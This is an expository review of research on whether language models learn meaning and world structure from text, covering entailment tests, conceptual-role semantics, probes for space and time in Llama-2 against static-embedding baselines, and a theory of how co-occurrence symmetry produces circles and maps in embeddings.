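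Real writers don't choose true sentences at random. A second proof assumes that they weigh how much a sentence tells the reader against the effort of writing it, and that the reader has taken in everything said so far. For these writers, Merrill and colleagues derived the condition that sentence x entails sentence y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping there, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping. The two are equal when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. An erratum later conceded that the test can wrongly report entailment for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

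The proof assumes a perfect model, and approximating one by counting sentences is impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training text, to handle sentences of four words, and about 10¹⁷ to handle sentences of ten. A model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that existing models did this well enough.

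Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models ranging from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the score separated entailed sentences from the rest better than chance, and it generally worked better with better models. However, the direction was the reverse of what the theory predicts. The theory says that writers avoid sentences that already follow from what they have said, but the models rated such sentences as more likely. Only some special cases, such as sentences with "and" and "or", followed the prediction.

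Real writers are quite redundant. Sentences entailed by the five sentences before them made up 0.24 per cent of Merrill and colleagues' sample from Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent of their sample from news articles. A writer who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about 0.001 per cent. People repeat themselves for emphasis and to sum up. In one restaurant review, the reviewer complains at length about watery oysters and then adds that the oysters were disappointing.

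The models therefore capture some information about entailment, although errors in their probability estimates could also have contributed to the reversal. Text does carry traces of these relations, as the original theory predicted, but not in the form it predicted. The researchers also needed human-labelled pairs to discover the reversal.

### Conceptual roles

The main philosophical reply to the octopus argument rejects its definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that many terms, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", have no object to refer to. Even for a postage stamp, the physical examples don't determine the concept. People can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. These all share the role of being paid for and attached to a letter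 so that the letter gets delivered.

On this view, a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. A model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery therefore has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they agree that the octopus lacks other parts, such as knowledge of what a coconut looks like.

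They also explain how a learner could infer these roles from text. People use concepts when they think, and text is a simplified projection of that use, so a learner may be able to work backwards. They compare this with a 1980 finding in physics that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from repeated measurements of just one. The comparison makes the idea plausible, but the physics result applies to systems that follow fixed laws, and nobody has proved anything similar for human writing.

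Researchers have matched the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary, using only separate texts in each. Piantadosi and Hill take this to support the view that relations among words carry much of their meaning. Bender and Koller admit that highly accurate translation learned from such texts would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest that translation might then not require understanding. If they can reply this way, hardly any result could count against them, so the dispute is partly about how to use the word "understanding".

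*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that uses his name, and that a model may be able to refer to things in the same way. In a 2022 survey, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

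Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, answer that belonging to a community is not enough. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that only the speaker's intention determines which. In their view, models have no such intentions. Yet they accept that readers can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the text models produce. That would be hard to explain if models retained no information about the world, so their conclusion is compatible with models preserving many world features.

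### One text, two maps

Piantadosi and Hill also claim that having the right relations lets someone determine what a word refers to. A small example tests this. Four towns lie along a straight road that runs from west to east, and local writers mention only which towns are neighbours: "Ash is next to Birch", "Birch is next to Cedar", "Cedar is next to Dell". Two maps fit:

| | Far west | Mid-west | Mid-east | Far east |
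|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dell |
| Map 2 | Dell | Cedar | Birch | Ash |

Both maps produce the same text. A learner can work out that the road from Ash to Cedar passes through Birch but can only guess which town is furthest west. Like the learner with the note about the drawers, it lacks 1 bit of information that more text of the same kind won't supply.

A reader who knows which way west is could use the sentence "Ash is west of Birch" to rule out the second map. But a learner that has only text knows "west" only through its relations to other words, so the second map fits again if the learner swaps "west" and "east" throughout. Ordinary English makes such swaps difficult because people also write that the sun sets in the west. The learner would have to swap sunrise and sunset too, and then everything people say about mornings and evenings. The more varied the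 text, the fewer swaps are likely to remain consistent with it.

The same sentences could describe something other than towns, such as four people standing in a queue. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following the philosopher David Lewis, argue more generally that any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations. This is a strong objection to the claim that text alone determines what words refer to. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even theories that base meaning on the roles of words require some interaction with the world.

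This objection is much weaker against the claim that text preserves structure. If somebody points to the town at the western end and says "Ash", we can identify the other three. A researcher who trains a probe for latitude supplies this kind of information, because the probe uses the known latitudes of the training cities to learn which direction in the activations corresponds to north. Good predictions for the remaining cities then show that the model's arrangement matches the real one, whether or not the model could have found north by itself. Causation raises a similar problem, since several causal explanations can fit the same record of which events occur together.

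### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A learner facing many possible interpretations might still tend towards the ones people use. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect this in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the full state contains everything that matters far from the system. Its other two claims are that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones.

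A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their individual movements have almost no predictable effect on the other side of the room, while the air's temperature and pressure do. Wentworth explains this by applying the data-processing inequality to each step as an influence spreads from one part of the world to the next. The information about the source falls until it levels off, and every later step passes on what remains. He calls a formal version of this the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which children whisper a message along a line.

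If the hypothesis is right, people tend to name the features that would be useful to any good predictor, which would make text an unusually good guide to the world. Text and image models partially converge, which fits the claim about different learners. But a learner couldn't use the hypothesis to work out which of the two maps is correct, since both have the same summaries apart from direction.

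In a detailed critique, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argue that the proofs fall well short of the claims, and they found little experimental support. The theorems describe which information persists in the environment but don't establish that people or neural networks learn it. Another problem with the claim about everyday concepts is that people name things for their own purposes. A gardener's "weed" is a plant in the wrong place, and no physical summary of plants would pick out that category.

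A network may also represent a simple feature of the world in a complicated way. Temperature is a single number, but a model might handle oven settings, weather reports and fevers separately, each well enough to predict the surrounding text. Its activations would then contain separate pieces of information about temperature but no single representation of it. A probe trained on recipes could fail on weather reports, even though the model predicted both kinds of text well. The theorems don't rule this out because they measure only the amount of information, not its form.

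### What the text must hold and what training must reward

A model can learn a feature of the world from text only if the text contains the information and training rewards the model for extracting it. When writers mention only neighbouring towns, their text lacks the information needed to tell east from west.

The second condition can fail even when the text contains everything needed. An invoice number determines its prime factors, but working them out would hardly ever help a model predict the next word of the invoice. The entailment test has the same weakness because it depends on the probability that a writer states the same sentence twice in a row, which people rarely do. Merrill and colleagues note that a model can therefore get this probability badly wrong and still predict ordinary text almost as well.

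## Reading places and dates from a model's activations

Places and dates are good features to test because text contains information about them, as Louwerse and Zwaan's newspaper map showed, and learning that information helps a language model predict words. A town's location, for example, helps it predict the words for the town's language, climate and neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such a map in the activations of language models. Their study is the best-known evidence that the models contain one.

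### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six lists of names with known positions in space or time. They ran each name through Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the name's last token in every layer. Then they fitted linear probes by ridge regression, which chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

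The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a probe with 4,096 to 8,192 weights per coordinate could fit chance patterns in the training names. The R² values below are for names held out of training.

| List | Names | Feature | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
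| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More flexible probes, with a layer of 256 neurons, did hardly any better than linear ones. The scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to compute the location whenever it reads the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores, however. Probes also worked fairly well on kinds of places missing from their training data.

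Gurnee and Tegmark presented these results as evidence against the view that language models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics. They concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". An earlier version of the paper had claimed "literal world models", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in *muddles about models*. He had little doubt about the results, but argued that a correlation with space or time is not a causal model of anything. The more careful final version acknowledges that the maps are not a causal model and that a model may not use a feature that can be decoded from its activations. It also includes some experiments on single neurons, which belong with the evidence on whether models use these features.

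### What the probe itself learns

A linear probe learns from real coordinates, so some of the map may be in the probe instead of the model. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could happen. Suppose the activations contain only a separate yes-or-no signal for each country. The probe can multiply every signal by the latitude of its country and add up the results:

predicted latitude = 60 × (in Norway) + 42 × (in Italy) + …

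Each country's signal is 1 for towns in that country and 0 for all others, so the probe puts every Norwegian town at 60 degrees north and every Italian town at 42. The probe would do well on unseen towns in both countries, but the model would have no information about which country is further north, because both latitudes come from the probe's training data. If a researcher swapped the coordinates of Norway and Kenya in those data, the probe would fit the false coordinates just as well.

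Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured proximity error, the share of other places whose predicted positions lie closer to that place's true position than its own prediction does. The error is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for random ones. For the largest model, it averaged 0.07 when the country was included and 0.16 when it was left out. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. Leaving out a New York borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance. The researchers took these results as weak evidence for a real map and said that they don't rule out signals for regions that cross national borders.

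The problem of separating what a model represents from what a probe learns predates these maps. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to use ELMo's activations to predict which of 45 part-of-speech labels a word had. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict those labels. Because the labels were random, a probe could only get them right by memorising which word had which label.

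A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real grammatical labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's score on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the same network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

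Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline but criticise this one because it gives each word a fixed random label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task therefore doesn't resemble natural language and rewards pure memorisation. Memorising single names can't explain the success with places, because the test names were new to the probe. A better control for the maps would assign a random location to each whole country. If a probe learned that false map as easily as the true one, its success would reveal little about how the model represents geography.

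### The same probes on static word embeddings

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a stricter requirement. A network has learned a world model only if no equally simple function can read the same information directly from the network's input data. They point out that co-occurrence statistics, which count how often words appear near each other, already contain a rough linear model of geography. They therefore think more work is needed to show that Llama-2 learned its maps in this sense.

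Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did much of that work by repeating the analysis for two of the six lists, the places worldwide and the historical figures, with the same kind of probe and the same division into training and test names. He used 300-dimensional static word embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. For example, the vector for "Columbia University" is the midpoint between those for "Columbia" and "University", and no network processes the name.

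These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death across three sets of embeddings. Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the three Llama-2 models, did much better, at 0.87 and 0.78. But the associations of the words in a name could account for about half of the variance that had looked like evidence of a world model.

Many places share a name, which puts averaged vectors at a disadvantage: the average for "Paris" mixes the associations of the French capital with those of Paris, Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on which articles link to each other. These vectors existed for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the figures, and the table compares all the methods on those names only. Pythia-2.8B is an older and smaller language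 model than Llama-2-7B.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Average of word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Entity vector (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
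| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For years of death, the entity vectors' results are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. For places, their R² is 0.11 lower, and the difference looks much larger when error is measured in kilometres. Llama-2's typical error is about the distance from London to Zurich, while the entity vectors' is closer to the distance from London to Istanbul.

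The entity vectors match Pythia on places in R², as Barenholtz says, but Pythia's median error is less than half of theirs. R² is based on squared errors, so a few enormous misses can outweigh many good predictions, whereas the median doesn't depend on how large the worst misses are. Pythia evidently places most names fairly well and some very badly. The median is the better measure of how accurate the map is for a typical town, and by that measure even the small language model is well ahead of the static vectors.

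Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of eastern, western, northern and southern places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". None of these words gives a coordinate, yet similarity to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. Why word statistics form such regular patterns needs a fuller explanation, but a probe can clearly use them without anything like a map.

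### Sorting into countries and centuries

A predictor can also get a high R² without having anything like a map. Suppose one country has towns at 58, 60 and 62 degrees north, and another has towns at 40, 42 and 44. The overall mean is 51, and the squared distances from it add up to 502. A predictor that uses only the country predicts 60 for every town in the first and 42 for every town in the second. Its squared errors add up to 16, so its R² is 1 − 16/502, or 0.97, even though its predictions don't show which of two towns in the same country is further north.

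Suppose a second predictor gets the order within each country backwards, guessing 62, 60 and 58 for the first and 44, 42 and 40 for the second. Its squared errors add up to 64, and its R² is still 0.87, about the score of Llama-2-7B on the real places.

Barenholtz ran the first of these tests on the real data. His predictor took each place's true country and returned the average position of that country's places in the training data. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's. For historical figures, a predictor given only the century of death had an R² that rounded to 1.00, because a century is a small part of the almost 2,800 years the list covers. An R² of 0.8 or 0.9 could therefore come from a representation that sorts names only by country and century, with some mistakes.

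To measure accuracy within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and from the true positions, then correlated the remainders (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For latitude, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35, Pythia 0.20 and the GloVe averages 0.06. For longitude, the scores were 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. Within centuries, none of these representations scored above 0.12 for the year of death. Llama-2's predictions within countries were so noisy that replacing each one with the average prediction for its true country raised the R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93.

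However, an analysis in his appendix is more favourable to the language model. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe. As expected, its R² dropped to almost zero, but it ordered places within countries much better than the original probe did, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Differences between countries account for about 96 per cent of the variance, so a probe fitted to the whole world mostly fits those differences and reads positions within countries poorly.

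The activations therefore contain more local geography than one would infer from the correlations of 0.35 and 0.23. Static embeddings also contain some of it, since removing their contribution as well lowered the two correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, but most of it remained. The activations could still reflect only which smaller group, such as a province, each place belongs to. Similarly, for the list of places in the United States, country labels can't explain the R² of 0.80 to 0.86, but state labels might, and Barenholtz didn't analyse that list.

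### Leaving out whole continents

If the activations contained a map in a consistent coordinate system, a probe trained on four continents should be able to place towns on the fifth. Barenholtz tested this by leaving out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn, and all the representations failed. Pooled over the five continents, the R² for Llama-2-7B was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is less accurate than guessing the average position of the test places. The entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68, and the other methods did worse than Llama-2 on both coordinates. For the Americas, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between Chicago and Karachi.

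This test is harsh because, without the Americas, the training data contain few places west of Portugal, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes it was trained on. Longitude also wraps around, so two neighbouring islands on either side of the 180-degree line have opposite coordinates, which a linear probe can't express. The failure shows that these probes don't find a single linear coordinate system that covers the world. A model could still have a map in some other form, perhaps a set of regional maps. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the representation is a mesh of reference points at several scales. Their milder test, which left out single countries, partly succeeded, probably because the neighbouring countries stayed in the training data.

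The results for time were less negative. Barenholtz divided the years of death into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out each in turn. The pooled R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, 0.11 for Pythia, and below zero for all the static vectors. When the period from 1600 to 1814 was left out, the median error for people who died in it was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 years for the GloVe averages. An R² of 0.19 is low, but unlike the static vectors, the language models had some success in placing people in an unseen period.

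### What the transformer adds

Llama-2's advantage over static embeddings on places comes mainly from the processing in its layers, not from better token vectors. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors that enter the model's first layer, the R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static embeddings. In the later layers it was 0.88 for both. Some of this gain must come from working out which place a name refers to, which is useful knowledge about the world but not a map of it.

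One way to express how much a model adds comes from Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg places each probe score between a floor, the R² that simple inputs already allow, and a ceiling, the best R² that the full input allows. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the model's share of it is

(R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For places, Llama-2-7B closes about 70 per cent of the gap between the score for the Wikipedia2Vec word averages and a perfect score of 1. It closes about half of the gap when the baseline is the entity vectors. Some names are ambiguous, so the highest achievable score must be lower than 1, and both shares are slight underestimates.

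Garg's experiments also show why comparing raw scores from different data can mislead. In small networks trained on statistical problems instead of language, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the type of data changed, because the new data contained less information to find. The share of the headroom stayed at about 80 per cent. Llama-2's low scores for New York may likewise be due as much to how little the names of schools and churches indicate their location as to the model.

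Of the two floors for Llama-2, word averages show what can be learned from the words in a name, and entity vectors show what fixed associations can achieve once somebody has identified the place. Barenholtz acknowledges that the second comparison favours the static vectors, because a language model has to identify the place by itself. The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists. But averaging ignores word order and context, so static embeddings probably understate what word associations can do.

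He also notes that Llama-2-7B was the largest language model he tested, and that larger ones may contain finer geography or do better on unseen continents. Gurnee and Tegmark's results give some reason to expect this, since the 70-billion-parameter model improved most on New York and the headlines, where the smaller models were weakest. He adds that his comparison can't separate the effects of a larger training text, a different training objective and a different architecture, and that it doesn't address whether a model uses the information. His results are good support for his claim that successful decoding is weak evidence for world models. He doesn't claim that language models lack them.

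Barenholtz suggests that researchers also test cases where the location or date differs from what the words imply. For example, a description might put a town with a Spanish name and Spanish-speaking neighbours in northern Norway. A representation of position should place the town in northern Norway, while one built from word associations should place it near Spain or Latin America.

### Newer models

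Studies from 2026 extend the evidence beyond Llama-2, though none settles the dispute. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for time and place without training a probe on coordinates, using commercial models from OpenAI, Google and others that turn a whole text into one vector. To find a direction for time, they subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, then ranked the remaining texts along that direction. This put American presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate order, and the method also recovered some geographic information.

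This reduces the worry that the probe supplies the map, because a few examples at each end contain far less information than thousands of coordinates. Barenholtz's worry remains, though, because speeches from 1990 and 2002 mention different topics and names, and word associations could put them in order without any timeline.

Models' answers are another kind of evidence. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well 14 models, including several from 2025, matched coordinates with places. They got the country right between 59 and 97 per cent of the time, but the city only between 1 and 23 per cent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 97 per cent on countries, 73 on provinces and 23 on cities. This resembles the coarse sorting in Llama-2's activations, though Gemini was also fairly accurate on provinces. But cities are also harder because there are far more of them, and a model's answers don't reveal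 everything in its activations.

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on geography within Los Angeles and London. The models described locations from their coordinates, and their descriptions were compared with those in Airbnb listings. Without extra training, two of the models did worse than a description picked at random from the training data, and the third did only slightly better. These scores may understate what the models have learned about the two cities, since they measure similarity to a host's wording, and an accurate description could be worded differently.

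After extra training with coordinates written as text, the models reproduced descriptions well for places included in that training. They did better on parts of the city left out of the training when they received each location as a continuous vector that keeps nearby places close together. Neighbouring points can have quite different coordinate tokens, so a model given text coordinates has to learn the layout of space as well as the facts about each place. The vectors supplied that layout, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had learned it from text.

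All these studies concern places that many texts mention. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) instead examined spatial relations that a model has to work out from a prompt, such as where objects end up after a series of moves. Probes on the activations reached an R² of at most about 0.4, though Garg's work shows that scores from such different data aren't strictly comparable. The representations for different kinds of task had little in common, and the study found no single representation of space that the models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used across its tasks.

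## How word co-occurrence produces circles, timelines and maps

Static word embeddings contain a rough map of the world, and language models arrange some other features in more regular shapes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that two older models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, place the days of the week and the months of the year around circles in their activations, with December next to January.

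Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer one explanation for the circles, timelines and maps. They derive all three from a regularity in how often words appear near each other in text. For example, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

### From word counts to vectors

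The theory starts with P_ij, the probability that words i and j appear within a few words of each other. If the words had nothing to do with each other, this would equal P_i × P_j, the product of their separate probabilities. The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from chance:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

The normalised co-occurrence of two words is 0 if they co-occur as often as expected by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often as that, and negative if they co-occur less often than expected. The normalised co-occurrence matrix is a table of these values for every pair of words.

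An embedding algorithm gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors until their dot products come close to the values in this matrix. (To get a dot product, multiply the matching numbers in two vectors and add up the results.) A vocabulary might have 25,000 words and each vector only a few hundred numbers, so the fit can't be perfect. The best one uses the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that keeps its shape when the matrix multiplies it and only changes in size. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it changes. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the matrix, so the best embedding keeps those and drops the rest. A word's coordinate for each pattern is

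√eigenvalue × the word's number in the eigenvector.

Karkada and three co-authors had shown in 2025 that Word2Vec does approximately this, although its designers never mentioned eigenvectors in its training objective.

### Four seasons at the corners of a square

Suppose the names of the four seasons have these normalised co-occurrences:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
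| Winter | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Opposite seasons co-occur a little over half as often as they would by chance, and neighbouring seasons exactly as often. How often two seasons co-occur depends only on the gap between them, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. Each row of the co-occurrence table is therefore the row above it moved one place to the right.

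The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, is an eigenvector. Multiplying the matrix by it gives 1 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−1) = 1.6 for winter, −1.6 for summer, and 0 for spring and autumn. This is 1.6 times the original pattern, so the eigenvalue is 1.6. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, has the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), both have an eigenvalue of 0.4.

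An embedding with two numbers per word keeps the two patterns at 1.6. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 turns its 1s into 0.71, and multiplying by √1.6 gives 0.89. The coordinates are therefore:

- Winter: (0.89, 0)
- Spring: (0, 0.89)
- Summer: (−0.89, 0)
- Autumn: (0, −0.89)

These are the corners of a square, in calendar order. A third number per word would add the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, bending the square into a saddle. Researchers who found the same shape for the months named it after the Pringle crisp. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) moves all the seasons equally, so it doesn't affect the shape.

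The seasons form a square in calendar order because words for distant times of year co-occur less than words for nearby ones. Symmetry alone would not guarantee this. If opposite seasons had a value of +0.6, the values would still depend only on the gap between seasons, but the eigenvalues would swap order. The alternating pattern would then dominate, putting winter and summer together, opposite spring and autumn.

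### Circles for months and curves for years

With any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle, the eigenvectors are waves. If there are n words, the one at position j has the coordinates

√(2/n) × [√λ₁ cos(2πj/n), √λ₁ sin(2πj/n), √λ₂ cos(4πj/n), √λ₂ sin(4πj/n), …]

where λ_k is the eigenvalue of the wave that completes k turns per cycle. (A fully alternating wave, such as the saddle pattern for the seasons, has a slightly different constant.) The text determines the eigenvalues:

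λ_k = sum over all gaps d of C(d) × cos(2πkd/n)

Here C(d) is the normalised co-occurrence of words d steps apart. For the seasons, λ₁ = 1 − 0.6 × cos(π) = 1.6, as before. The first cosine and sine complete one cycle a year and together trace a circle. The next cosine and sine complete two cycles a year and bend the circle.

Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of months falls roughly exponentially as the gap between them grows. Slower waves then have larger eigenvalues, so plotting the two leading directions gives a clean circle.

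Years don't wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are the ends of a line. If the earliest year is at x = −1, the latest is at x = 1, and co-occurrence falls as exp(−distance/σ), the coordinates are again sines and cosines of x. The size of the nth wave is

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

where kₙ is the wave's frequency and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The slowest wave separates early years from late ones. The next separates the middle of the period from both ends, and the two together bend the timeline into a horseshoe. Faster and smaller waves add ripples to the curve.

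Places vary in two dimensions and are unevenly spaced, so their eigenvectors have no simple formula. Karkada and colleagues instead calculated them from a matrix in which the co-occurrence of two American states depends only on the distance between them. The leading eigenvectors again change slowly across the map.

### How a linear probe reads a coordinate from waves

Linear probes can read years and latitudes from a representation made of waves because a weighted sum of waves can follow a straight line over a limited range. The slowest wave for the years rises through the middle of the period but turns back near the ends, and the probe can straighten it by adding faster waves.

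Karkada and colleagues proved that with the r leading components of a D-dimensional feature, the squared error of the best linear probe falls at least about as fast as r^(−1/D). Using four times as many components cuts this upper bound to about a quarter for a timeline and about half for a map. The proof assumes evenly spaced features that wrap around, which years don't. Still, when they trained probes on Wikipedia embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years fell at the predicted rate. The error on the held-out years peaked sharply when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years. A penalty on large weights, like the one in Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, removed this peak.

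This may also help explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on continents left out of their training. A sum of waves that follows longitude across Europe and Asia need not follow it across the Americas. Karkada and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Tests on embeddings and language models

For their main test, Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence of two months or two years depended mostly on the time between them, and the embeddings traced the circle and the curves that the formulas predict. The curve for the years has small kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the words for those years co-occur in ways the time between them doesn't explain. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually not their overall scale, partly because its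 simple form assumes that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has thousands.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, quantified the result for the months of the year, using a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The gap between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in their co-occurrence. Neighbouring months lay about 31 degrees apart on the circle, compared with 30 on a perfect circle. The cosine between the predicted and actual vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, averaged 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the months' names. Months also formed a circle in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), where small networks learned only to compress lists of the words in a line or paragraph.

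The proofs don't cover language models. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, prompts such as "The month of the year is January", and its activations for the months formed the predicted circle. Its activations for years formed a similar curve but also reflected the digits in each year. The model receives each digit as a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations.

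The evidence for maps is weaker. The leading patterns for the 48 contiguous states looked much alike in the theoretical model, the word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns texts into vectors. But Karkada and colleagues judged this similarity by eye and chose the theoretical model's two parameters the same way. They also left out Gemma 2 2B's largest component because it mainly picked out states with two-token names, such as New York.

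### Why the circle survives without the month pairs

People often list the months in order, so the circle might come only from lists and date ranges. Karkada and colleagues tested this by removing the information about which months occur near each other. They set every month–month entry in the matrix to 0, the value for chance, and kept the entries for months with all other words. Their abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but that would have been a bigger change, because it would also have altered the counts for the other words in those sentences.

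In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the values that the researchers had erased.

A small example shows how other words can restore an erased relation. The entries between "winter" and "summer" are set to 0 here, but both words keep their relations to "snow" and "beach":

| | Winter | Summer | Snow | Beach |
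|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Summer | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Snow | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Beach | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue is about 3.24. An embedding with one number per word gives winter 0.67, summer −0.67, snow 1.08 and beach −1.08. Winter and summer land on opposite sides of zero, with a dot product of −0.45, because winter has to be near snow and summer has to be far from it. This happens because the embedding has too few dimensions for a perfect fit, which would give winter and summer a dot product of 0.

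In the theory, the time of year is a latent variable, an unstated quantity that affects many words at once. Each word has a season t_i in which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently of each other once the season is fixed, then averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j × (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

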